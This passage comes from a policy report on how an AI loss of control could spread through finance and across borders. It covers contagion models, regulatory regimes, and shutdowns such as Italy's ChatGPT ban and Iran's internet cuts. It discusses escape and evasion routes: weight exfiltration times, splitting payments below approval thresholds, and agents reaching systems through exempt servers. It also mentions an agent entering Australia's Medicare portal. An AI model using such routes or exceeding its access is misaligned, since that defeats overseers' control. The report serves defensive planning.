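Financial regulators have gone furthest to address this dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their resilience, report serious incidents, and have an exit strategy for each supplier that supports a critical function. It also puts the most important suppliers under direct European oversight. The authorities have designated 19 of them, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

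The UK's critical third parties regime works similarly. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and three regulators jointly oversee them. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury designated five more companies in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). The rules cover only their services to the financial sector, and financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

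Google's London outage came three months after the company's designation. Regulators could ask Google for information under the regime, but Revolut's cards still stopped working. One power failure so early is too little to judge the rules fairly, and overseers may well learn more about shared weaknesses than any single bank could.

These rules fit a loss of control less well. UK financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can bear, usually expressed as a length of time. Shelby points out that an AI that stays online but acts wrongly never breaches such a limit. The rules also reward keeping services running, but containing an AI in the control plane might require a provider to stop them. Shelby recommends that firms rate each AI system by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it, and rehearse a fallback for those that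 are critical and hard to replace.

None of the first four companies the UK designated as critical third parties was a specialist AI firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI.

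## Losses passed on through the financial system

After engineers repair an outage at a cloud provider, the money its customers lost is still gone. If some of those customers then cannot pay what they owe, their lenders and suppliers lose money too, even those that have never used that cloud. Damage from an AI loss of control could spread in the same way, by four routes: unpaid claims, falling prices of assets that many investors hold, payments that stop, and withdrawals by people who cannot tell which firms are in trouble.

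People or ordinary software caused every event in this section, so these events are analogies for an AI loss of control. Several researchers have modelled losses that begin with a failing AI system, but their results come from theory and simulation.

### Unpaid claims

Economists often work out who bears an unpaid debt with a model that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. A firm in the model pays its debts in full if it can. If it can't, it hands over everything it has, and each creditor gets the same fraction of what the firm owes them. For firm *i* this gives

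*p_i* = min(*d_i*, *e_i* + Σ_j *π_ji* × *p_j*),

where *p_i* is what the firm pays, *d_i* is what it owes and *e_i* is the value of its other assets. The sum is what it receives from its own debtors, with *π_ji* as the share of firm *j*'s debts that *j* owes to *i*.

In a simple example, firm A owes firm B 100, B owes firm C 90, and B has 20 of other assets. If A pays in full, B has 120, pays C and keeps 30 as equity, the part that belongs to its owners. If A can pay only 40, B has 60 and pays all of it to C. B's equity absorbs 30 of the missing 60, and C loses the other 30.

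| A pays B | B pays C | B's remaining equity | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 70 |

C loses nothing if A pays at least 70. If A pays less, C loses the difference, even though it has never dealt with A.

Debts in real networks often run in circles, so what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends on what A pays. The model therefore calculates payments in rounds. The first round starts with every firm paying in full, identifies the firms that cannot, and reduces their payments. The next round checks whether those reductions leave any other firms unable to pay. Each round either finds a new defaulter or ends the calculation, so a network of 200 banks needs at most 200 rounds. The rounds are steps in the calculation and do not correspond to days.

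The basic model passes a loss from one firm to another without making it larger. Real insolvencies add costs, because lawyers charge fees and firms sell assets in a hurry. If B gets only 10 for its other assets instead of 20, it pays C 50, and C's loss rises from 30 to 40.

The trading loss at Knight Capital, a US broker, shows how equity can limit how far a loss spreads. On 1 August 2012, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending orders repeatedly. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. While trying to stop the orders, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the case is a close analogy for a loss of control because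 its operators could not promptly stop it. Knight's trading partners got their money because its capital covered the first part of the loss and a group of investors put in $400 million within days. Knight merged with a competitor the following year.

### Falling prices

A fall in prices reaches everyone who holds the same assets, whether or not they have dealt with the firm where the trouble began. It grows when some holders have borrowed to buy. Consider a fund with 100 of shares, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 of loans, whose lenders will finance no more than five times its own money. A 5% fall leaves it with 95 of shares and 15 of its own money, which supports only 75 of shares, so it has to sell 20. In general, a fund that keeps its assets at *L* times its own money must respond to a price fall by selling

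(*L* − 1) × the percentage fall

as a share of its original holdings. At *L* = 2, the same 5% fall forces it to sell only 5%.

When funds are forced to sell, prices fall further and other funds have to sell too. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by another *k*%, the total fall is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first. At *k* = 0.3 a 10% fall becomes about 14%, and at *k* = 0.8 it would become 50%. The spiral weakens when investors who haven't borrowed buy the assets, because they can wait for prices to recover.

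On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, a US fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%.

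An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those before the crash. The damage stayed small largely because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell, so buyers had good reason to return. Buyers would have less reason to return if a loss of control had done lasting harm to those companies.

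Forced selling has already affected AI investments. Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* (2026), a Swedish article on the International Monetary Fund's October stability report, describes an example given by the IMF. In July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness took losses on large, concentrated AI positions it had bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell.

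### Stopped payments

A late payment can do damage even when everyone involved is solvent. If B has 20, expects 100 from A in the morning, and owes C 90 by the afternoon, a delay in A's payment leaves B 70 short. B may be able to borrow the 70 overnight for a little interest, but if it can't, it defaults on a debt that it could have paid the next day.

According to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*, a software bug in internal systems slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, on 16 November 2026. The delays spread to customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks when they sent money to Chase or received money from it. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that transactions were posting normally again by about 6.30 pm Eastern time.

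The delays reached other banks only through individual payments. Those banks' systems kept working, and so did the network of Zelle, a service for sending money between accounts at different banks. Some customers complained of difficulty getting into their online accounts, but Chase said its customers still had access and the fault was not "a systemic issue", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026). Chase fixed the fault the same day. Many household and business payments can wait until evening, but markets in which banks settle large sums with one another several times a day can tolerate much less delay.

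An earlier fault at a shared payment company lasted longer. In November 2023, The Clearing House, which runs one of the two US networks for salaries and bills, sent banks some payment instructions with the names and account numbers masked, so the banks could not tell whose money it was. CBS News' *Customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks* reported that customers were still waiting for their wages on the Monday, four days after the error, although the Federal Reserve had declared the problem resolved on the Friday. Fixing the system did not correct the instructions already sent. An AI that corrupted payment records would leave a similar backlog, and banks would also have to work out which records they could trust.

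### Withdrawals from firms that may be healthy

A bank lends out most of its customers' money. Suppose a bank has 15 in cash, 93 in loans and 100 in deposits, which leaves 8 of equity, and it gets only 80% of a loan's value when it sells in a hurry. It can meet withdrawals of up to 47 by paying out its cash and selling 40 of loans for 32, but the loss of 8 on those sales uses up its equity. If withdrawals go beyond 47, the last customers to withdraw will not get all their money back, so each customer has a reason to withdraw before the others.

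Uncertainty about which banks are affected can lead customers to withdraw money from sound ones. If customers know that an AI agent has corrupted the accounts of one bank in ten, but not which one, and expect that bank's customers to lose half their money, a customer of any of the ten faces an expected loss of 5%. Moving the money costs almost nothing. Deposit insurance removes most of this incentive for ordinary savers, but large company balances often exceed the insured limit, and crypto exchanges generally have no public insurance.

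On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) reports that most of it left within about 20 minutes and that two blockchain analysis firms attributed the theft to North Korea. Binance suspended withdrawals and said it would cover the losses itself. Until withdrawals resumed, customers held only a claim on Binance, not coins they controlled, as The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) points out.

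Withdrawals began to reopen on 1 November, about two and a half days after the theft. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* reports that Binance held $171 billion in assets before the theft, so the outflow was about 2% of its assets. The analytics site DefiLlama put the outflow at $4.36 billion, which is still under 3%. Binance objected that this figure left out money it had moved to its own new wallet, according to The News International's *Binance users pull billions as payouts resume*.

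Binance had already replaced about 95% of the stolen assets by the time it reopened, so customers had little to gain by leaving first. Binance's size makes a failure there dangerous, but it also made customers slower to leave. One investment manager told The Straits Times that his firm would stay because Binance has the deepest market.

The Block's *Binance* (2026), which is favourable to the exchange throughout, stresses that the theft took less than 5% of its reserves, whereas Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down. The comparison is too favourable to Binance, because an exchange's reserves mostly back what it owes its customers. By The Block's own figures, Binance held 100.04% of the bitcoin it owed customers two days after the theft, which left almost no surplus to absorb losses. Customers were safe because the company had billions of its own outside those reserves. Its emergency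 fund of about $1 billion was too small to cover the roughly $3.3 billion of stolen assets still missing after the freezes. A less profitable exchange with the same percentage loss might have had to pass the shortfall on to its customers.

The theft did have some effects on others. Shares in the exchange Coinbase fell 4.8%, although the company said the theft had not affected it. Traders who had borrowed to buy crypto had about $1.5 billion of their positions liquidated. The Block found that bitcoin fell 3.5% in the first four hours. The value of orders close to the market price in Binance's main bitcoin futures market dropped from $113 million to $71 million but had fully recovered by 2 November.

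### Models that start from an AI failure

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use to estimate expected losses on loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount it has lent. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, meaning how much it can reach. If an agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and the bank loses half of each wrong $20,000 payment, the expected loss is $1 per payment. If instead one instruction in 10,000 is bad and triggers 500 such wrong payments, the expected loss is $500 per instruction.

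Agents on a shared model add a risk that does not shrink as the fleet grows, as the correlation formula for many services on one model showed. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents can also respond to one another, and if they defer more to their peers under stress, their failures become correlated even without a shared fault. In another part of the model, each firm spends too little on prevention because it bears only some of the damage it passes on.

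Nagaraj and Lee's strongest conclusion is that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. This largely follows from their assumption that a review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The Binance theft gives some reason to question how often that assumption holds in finance. A crypto transfer is in principle final, but about half of the stolen assets turned out to be recoverable or at least freezable, because the companies that issue some of the tokens had kept the power to block them. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their numbers illustrative, and the views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

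In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulates an attack on one of 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. At each step, an infected vendor may infect other vendors that share a customer with it, and vendors recover as they install repairs. An infected vendor may disrupt the banks that use it, and banks that depend more on AI are more likely to be disrupted. Badly disrupted banks pass losses to other banks through a network of 1,400 financial links, and a bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed a set fraction of its capital.

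Across 150 simulated attacks, attacking the most critical vendors caused on average about 8.3 times the losses of attacking mid-ranking vendors, although the most critical vendors' criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high. Losses rose faster than the scores because a critical vendor serves more banks, and those banks then pass losses to one another. One vendor in the simulated system served 194 of the 220 banks. Attacks on the least critical vendors typically caused losses close to zero. Losses also depended heavily on how quickly vendors repaired their systems, which took nearly two weeks on average.

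Leytes generated all the data and warns that the results are not forecasts for real institutions. Some assumptions probably make the spread too easy. Two vendors can infect each other just because they share a customer, and since one vendor serves 88% of the banks, it shares a customer with almost every other vendor. But the main runs also leave out withdrawals by worried depositors, which the model can include and which would probably increase the spread. The simulation starts with an attacker compromising a vendor, not an AI acting by itself, though this would make little difference to the banks.

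For falling prices, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems receive similar signals. The strength of the feedback is

*r* = *φρβ*/*λ′*,

where *φ* is the share of investors using AI, *ρ* is how alike their signals are, *β* is how strongly their predictions feed back into the value they are trying to predict, and *λ′* is how far an order moves the price. Extreme losses grow by 1/(1 − *r*), the same form as the forced-selling spiral. From the holdings of 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024, Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

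If *β* were zero, similar signals alone would make prices more volatile but would not amplify extreme losses in this way. Meng and Chen estimate *β* only indirectly. They also infer the share of AI users from how alike managers' holdings became, but holdings can converge for simpler reasons, such as many funds buying the same few technology shares. One result supports their account. In periods of stress, the returns of the managers they classify as AI users were about as spread out as in calm periods, while the spread among the others grew by about 41%. But the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so the evidence is not conclusive.

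*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) also reports that better language-model agents behave more alike. This fits the earlier finding that accurate models tend to share mistakes. It means each bank could improve its own agent while the banks as a group became more likely to sell at the same moment. None of the four studies observed a real loss of control spreading through finance, so their percentages should not go into a contingency plan. They do help identify what would make such an event worse, especially dependence on a few vendors and similar behaviour under stress.

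### How much finance depends on AI firms

Financial firms also have money invested in the AI industry. If an AI developer had to withdraw its main product after a loss of control, it would lose revenue, and the firms that financed it would lose money even if the AI had never affected their systems.

Borrowing is the fastest-growing link. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports, using the Bank's figures, that hyperscalers (the large technology firms that build data centres) will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Investors have also borrowed more. Realtid reports the IMF's estimate that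 hedge funds' share positions and borrowing against shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since 2024.

Suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) summarizes the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Hyperscalers led about $300 billion of investments in financially weaker AI companies, and the deals also involved about $650 billion of debt. In return, the AI companies promised to buy $1.4 trillion of computing and chips. These sums measure different things, so they cannot be added together.

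Such a deal exposes the supplier to the same customer in several ways. For example, a chip maker with 50 of capital might own shares worth 20 in an AI company, guarantee 15 of that company's debt and expect a profit of 10 from its orders. The chip maker might regard each as a modest risk. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses the shares and the guaranteed amount, leaving it with 15 of capital, and it doesn't earn the profit of 10 that would have helped rebuild that capital. Its own lenders then face a much weaker borrower.

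In April 2026 the IMF judged that trouble in circular financing would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October it was more worried, and warned that the debt and the circular deals could amplify a fall in AI share prices.

Ordinary savers are exposed to losses through index funds. In October 2025 seven technology companies made up 33% of the S&P 500, according to *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (The Irish Times, 2025). A 30% fall in those seven would lower the index by about 10% if other share prices stayed the same.

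A sell-off in the autumn of 2026 tested these links. By 20 November the Nasdaq was 18% below its 6 October peak, a loss of roughly $8.7 trillion in market value, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Analysts blamed doubts about returns on AI spending, uncertainty over data-centre construction and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the falls spread little to other markets. US government bonds rose as investors looked for safety, which reduced losses for those who held both shares and bonds.

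Bonds may protect investors less the next time share prices fall. The IMF noted in April that bonds had become a less dependable hedge against falling shares, and the Bank of England warns that larger losses could force global investors to sell government bonds too. In July the Bank estimated that a sharp AI-led fall in share prices could lower UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

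A loss of control could set off such a fall more abruptly than doubts about profits could. Investors would not know at first whether other companies' models had the same fault, so they might sell all AI shares at once, much as depositors might leave all ten banks. Regulators have begun to treat this trigger as realistic. The Bank of England's November report cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors risks that could cross borders. Its chair, Bailey (2026), warned about both a disorderly market correction and frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. In the letter, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

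### What a freeze can stop

A bank can block an account within minutes of deciding to, and payment companies can stop a firm's transfers within hours. The table compares how quickly people or automatic systems acted in the events above and what remained afterward.

| Event | Action | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | The exchange paused trading automatically | Seconds, once prices hit a limit | Completed trades, some of which exchanges cancelled |
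| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff stopped the faulty software | About 45 minutes | A loss of over $460 million |
| Binance, 2026 | Token issuers froze stolen assets | Within about a day | About half of the stolen assets |
| Chase, 2026 | The bank repaired its own fault | Same day | Delayed payments to work through |

Stopping payments can increase the losses. In the three-firm example, A can pay 40, and C loses 30. If an AI agent takes over A's accounts and the authorities freeze all of A's payments, B receives nothing and C loses 70. The freeze costs C much less if it ends before B's debt to C falls due, because B can then pay the 60 it would have paid without the freeze. Some debts fall due within hours and others within months, so a two-day freeze that ruins one creditor may not harm another. A central bank can cover the delay by lending B the 40, secured against A's payment. In April the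 IMF urged policymakers to have such lending facilities ready.

Blocking only the agent's payments would let the firm's others through, but only if someone can tell them apart. In a draft earlier in 2026, the FSB suggested requiring human approval for transactions above a threshold, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). An agent could get around a $10,000 threshold by splitting $1 million into slightly more than 100 payments, so the rule also needs a limit on the total. In the same draft, the FSB suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped this idea in October and now tells banks that agents do not reason like people.

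Automatic pauses work better against sudden falls than against slow ones. US exchanges now halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. On 20 November 2026 the index fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, without triggering any of these limits.

Revoking the agent's access stops new transfers but does not cancel existing claims. A still owes B 100, the chip maker has still guaranteed the AI company's debt, and an investor still owns the shares. Detection can also be slow. Leytes points out that a corrupted model could distort lending decisions for weeks before the losses were large enough for a regulator to see, and by then the bank would have made the bad loans.

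Once a claim has gone bad, only new money can stop the loss from spreading. Knight found investors within days, and before customers could withdraw, Binance used its own funds to replace most of what it had lost. In both cases the size of the loss was known and fixed. After a loss of control, outsiders might not know for weeks how much the AI had moved or corrupted, and investors would be slow to rescue a firm without knowing how much it had lost.

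## Data links across borders

An AI system usually needs a data connection to act in another country. These connections are in constant use because people in most countries rely on AI services that run on servers abroad. A government could cut the links that cross its border to try to keep a loss of control out, or to confine one that began inside the country.

The cuts described here are all analogies, because no AI had acted without authorization in any of these cases. Italy blocked a chatbot over privacy, European regulators acted against transfers of personal data, and Iran shut down its internet during protests and war.

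### What crosses a border

When a clinic in Lisbon uses a model hosted in Virginia, each request goes to Virginia and the answer comes back. The provider usually keeps logs of both, sometimes in a third country. If the product is an agent, its answers may include commands that run on the clinic's computers, so it can act in Portugal while its weights stay in Virginia. Weights cross a border when a provider copies them to a data centre abroad, when someone in another country downloads an open-weight model, or when a thief copies them to another country.

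The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, take up a terabyte, about 170 million times the size of a 1,000-word answer (about 6 kilobytes). A limit on traffic volume would therefore slow the copying of a model much more than its use. It would do little against distillation, because a model can pick up another's habits by training on its ordinary answers, and copiers already evade access bans with networks of false accounts.

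*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organization RAND, cites an estimate that undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents. More than 600 such cables were in service or planned in early 2025. Land cables and satellites provide other routes. Networks pass traffic to one another at exchange points, and estimates of their number worldwide range from 1,000 to 1,500. Large technology companies also have private connections that bypass the exchange points. Most countries therefore have several international connections, and if one is closed, traffic moves to the others.

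Networks find routes to each other with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces the addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks lose their routes to it.

### Thirteen minutes for a terabyte

A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can move the weights in about 13 minutes, which is much less time than governments take to act.

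| Government action | Time taken | Terabyte copies the link could carry meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Iran takes its three main operators offline, February 2026 | About 5 hours | 22 |
| Players in a RAND exercise learn that AI agents are behind a cyberattack | About a week of game time | About 750 |
| Italy orders a halt to ChatGPT after a data breach, March 2023 | 10 days | About 1,080 |

The exercise is the only entry in the table that involves an AI out of control, and the week it lists is an assumption of the scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the exercise, in which people playing the US president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a global attack by rogue AI agents. Knowing who was responsible proved key to shaping an international response, but RAND told the players only in the second round.

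One stolen copy of the weights is enough, so even a five-hour response would be too slow. But a 13-minute transfer is close to the fastest case, and it would require access to the weights, a link carrying no other traffic and suitable hardware at the other end. A thief might also copy slowly to hide the transfer among ordinary traffic, which would give defenders more time but make the theft harder to notice.

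### Blocking one service: ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach that exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported on 31 March that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority's president had issued the order alone as an urgent measure on 30 March, and the authority ratified it on 8 April. The legal newsletter IRIS Merlin reports that OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, so Italy did not have to filter any traffic. Service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to the Garante's concerns, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

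In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Releases are rare, and broader measures of output did not change significantly.

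The same economists later replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to correct. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates that productivity in Italy fell 8.7% in the first week.

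These estimates differ even on whether output rose or fell, so the ban probably did programmers little lasting harm. But ChatGPT was only four months old then, and a similar ban now would also stop agents that firms have built into their daily work.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so a request from Milan can appear to come from Zurich. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban raised Italy's index of Google searches about VPNs by 52 percentage points on the first working day. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of hard-to-block entry points to the Tor network rose by about 9% that week. These figures don't measure leakage, because they don't show how many people kept using ChatGPT. The 2024 paper notes that many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so leakage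 was probably higher at home than at work.

A block like Italy's would leave two more gaps in a loss of control. People could still reach OpenAI's models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on the company's technology and stayed available. The block also worked only on requests from Italy, so it would not have stopped an agent on OpenAI's servers from connecting to an Italian website. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal this way in 2026.

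### Suspending data transfers by law

EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data stays adequately protected. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers, and in July 2020 it struck down the replacement. After each ruling, most companies kept sending data under standard contract terms that the EU had already approved.

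On 12 May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. On 10 July the European Commission approved a third agreement with the United States, which gave Meta a new legal basis before the deadline. The transfers continued in full throughout.

The comparison understates how quickly regulators can respond, because nobody treated these cases as emergencies. The Italian order shows that a European regulator can act within days, and EU data protection law lets regulators suspend data flows to a recipient abroad. But such an order works only if the company obeys it and can stop the flow. An agent already ignoring its operators would not comply, and the operators could enforce the order only by regaining control or cutting the agent's connections. The law also covers only personal data,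 so it often would not apply to model weights. Governments would more likely use trade controls to stop weights from leaving.

### Shutting down a country's internet: Iran

Iran has gone furthest in cutting itself off. It shut down most international internet access during its war with Israel in June 2025, again on 8 January 2026 during nationwide protests, and a third time on 28 February 2026, hours after American and Israeli airstrikes began. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, found that traffic fell to well under 1% of previous levels in the third shutdown. It began to recover on 26 May, 87 days after that shutdown started.

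Iran's government restricted internet access without physically disconnecting the country. Madory explains in *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026) that Egypt made itself unreachable in 2011 by withdrawing its routes, whereas Iran left most of its routes in place and blocked the traffic on them, so it could give selected users full access while denying it to everyone else. *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), by the Iranian digital rights project Filterwatch, reports that newsrooms, some government systems and people with approved SIM cards had access from the first hours. One mobile operator sold unfiltered packages that reportedly kept working, and a government plan for businesses began with 500 users, who had to prove their identity and show a business licence.

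Iran's domestic network, which has its own search engines, maps, messaging apps and government sites, suffered little disruption. It took over more smoothly than in January, which helps explain how the main operators could go offline in about five hours. A country without such a network would also lose many domestic services, and could not build one during a crisis.

People also found their own connections. Filterwatch reports that volunteers had supplied thousands of Starlink satellite terminals and that owners were sharing them with friends and relatives over the domestic network, which could multiply each terminal's reach by up to 20. In early March the group had seen no direct jamming of Starlink for two days, but fewer terminals were entering the country and some cost as much as $4,000, about twice the price earlier that month. If a terminal can upload 20 megabits per second, it can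 send a terabyte abroad in 4.6 days, well within an 87-day shutdown.

Total traffic can also understate what gets through. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), a brief article and weak evidence, reports that Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its normal level near the start of the third shutdown to above 75% by the end, while overall traffic stayed below 1%. The data cannot show whether ordinary households could reach their money. A Bitcoin transaction is only a few hundred bytes, as is an instruction to an agent, so a shutdown that stops nearly all video may stop a much smaller share of commands.

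Dovhaniuk (2026), in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, puts losses from the shutdown at more than $6 million a day, or over $520 million in 87 days, without giving a method. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026), a gigabyte in Tehran at times cost about $7.50, roughly 100 times the price afterwards, when 30 gigabytes cost $2.25. People who worked online lost their incomes, and some sold their equipment. Just after service was restored, device connectivity was at 86% of its earlier level, but traffic was at only 40%. A month later, Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, reported that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok remained very hard to reach, even with a VPN.

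Iran restricted internet access to control what its people could read and say, which is a different task from containing an AI. It exempted government offices, the media and selected businesses. An agent inside one of those would have kept its connection, much as OpenAI's agents escaped through the one server that could fetch software for them. The domestic network would also have let an agent keep spreading inside the country.

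### RAND's study of a global shutdown

If an AI had already spread around the world, a national shutdown would come too late. Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against such an AI if it threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. One option is to shut down the global internet to stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating.

An attempt to shut down the internet could target routing, but the companies that run the backbone would have to withdraw their BGP announcements at almost the same time, and many of them are outside the United States. It could instead target the domain name system, which turns names into addresses. Vermeer thinks this may be easier, because twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers and nine of those organizations have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records,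 so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day.

Vermeer thinks both methods might be feasible, at least temporarily, but doubts they would stop a capable AI, which could use numerical addresses instead of names or set up new routes through machines it controlled. Disconnecting the cables and exchange points would be more robust, but Vermeer considers it infeasible because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Even then, private links and satellites would remain.

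Any of these measures would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and organize that work without the internet. Industrial control systems, finance and public safety also depend on the internet, so a shutdown would itself do great damage.

The other two options look no better. Detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land and might provoke a nuclear war. Releasing other AI programs to compete with the rogue one or delete it is still speculative and could create a second loss of control. Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should therefore focus on prevention and on planning with other countries.

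This pessimism applies to a problem that is already global. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to a data centre, and notes that advance planning could allow rapid local, regional and national responses. A localized loss of control leaves time for such responses, at least at the start.

### Who else loses service

Iran could cut its data links abroad partly because few foreigners depend on computers there. If a country that hosts data or computing for others did the same, it would also disrupt services for people abroad who have no say in the decision.

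| What foreign users rely on | What happens when the host country cuts its links |
|---|---|
| An AI model on its servers | Products built on the model stop answering |
| Records stored only there | Owners cannot read them until the link returns |
| Cloud sign-in and administration | Servers elsewhere may run, but staff may be unable to change them |
| Payment systems | Cards and transfers fail abroad |
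| Cables and exchange points on its territory | Traffic between other countries slows or stops |

The AWS and Google Cloud outages have already caused sign-in and payment failures like these in other countries. The last row could matter most for the United States. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50–70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in one Virginia county in 2016. That share may have changed since, but closing those data centres would clearly affect many countries.

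Governments host one another's data too. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in case an attack or disaster destroys the originals. If Luxembourg cut its links to contain an AI agent, Estonia would lose access to these copies, possibly just when it needed them.

Because the costs fall partly on other countries, a host may cut its data links when it shouldn't or keep them open when it should cut them. Suppose a full cut costs the host $1 billion a day and other countries $4 billion, and prevents $3 billion a day of damage inside the host. The host gains $2 billion a day, but the world loses $2 billion. If the agent does its damage abroad instead, the host has no financial reason to cut, even when the damage far exceeds $5 billion a day. Countries at risk could block the host's traffic at their own borders, but they would lose the same services.

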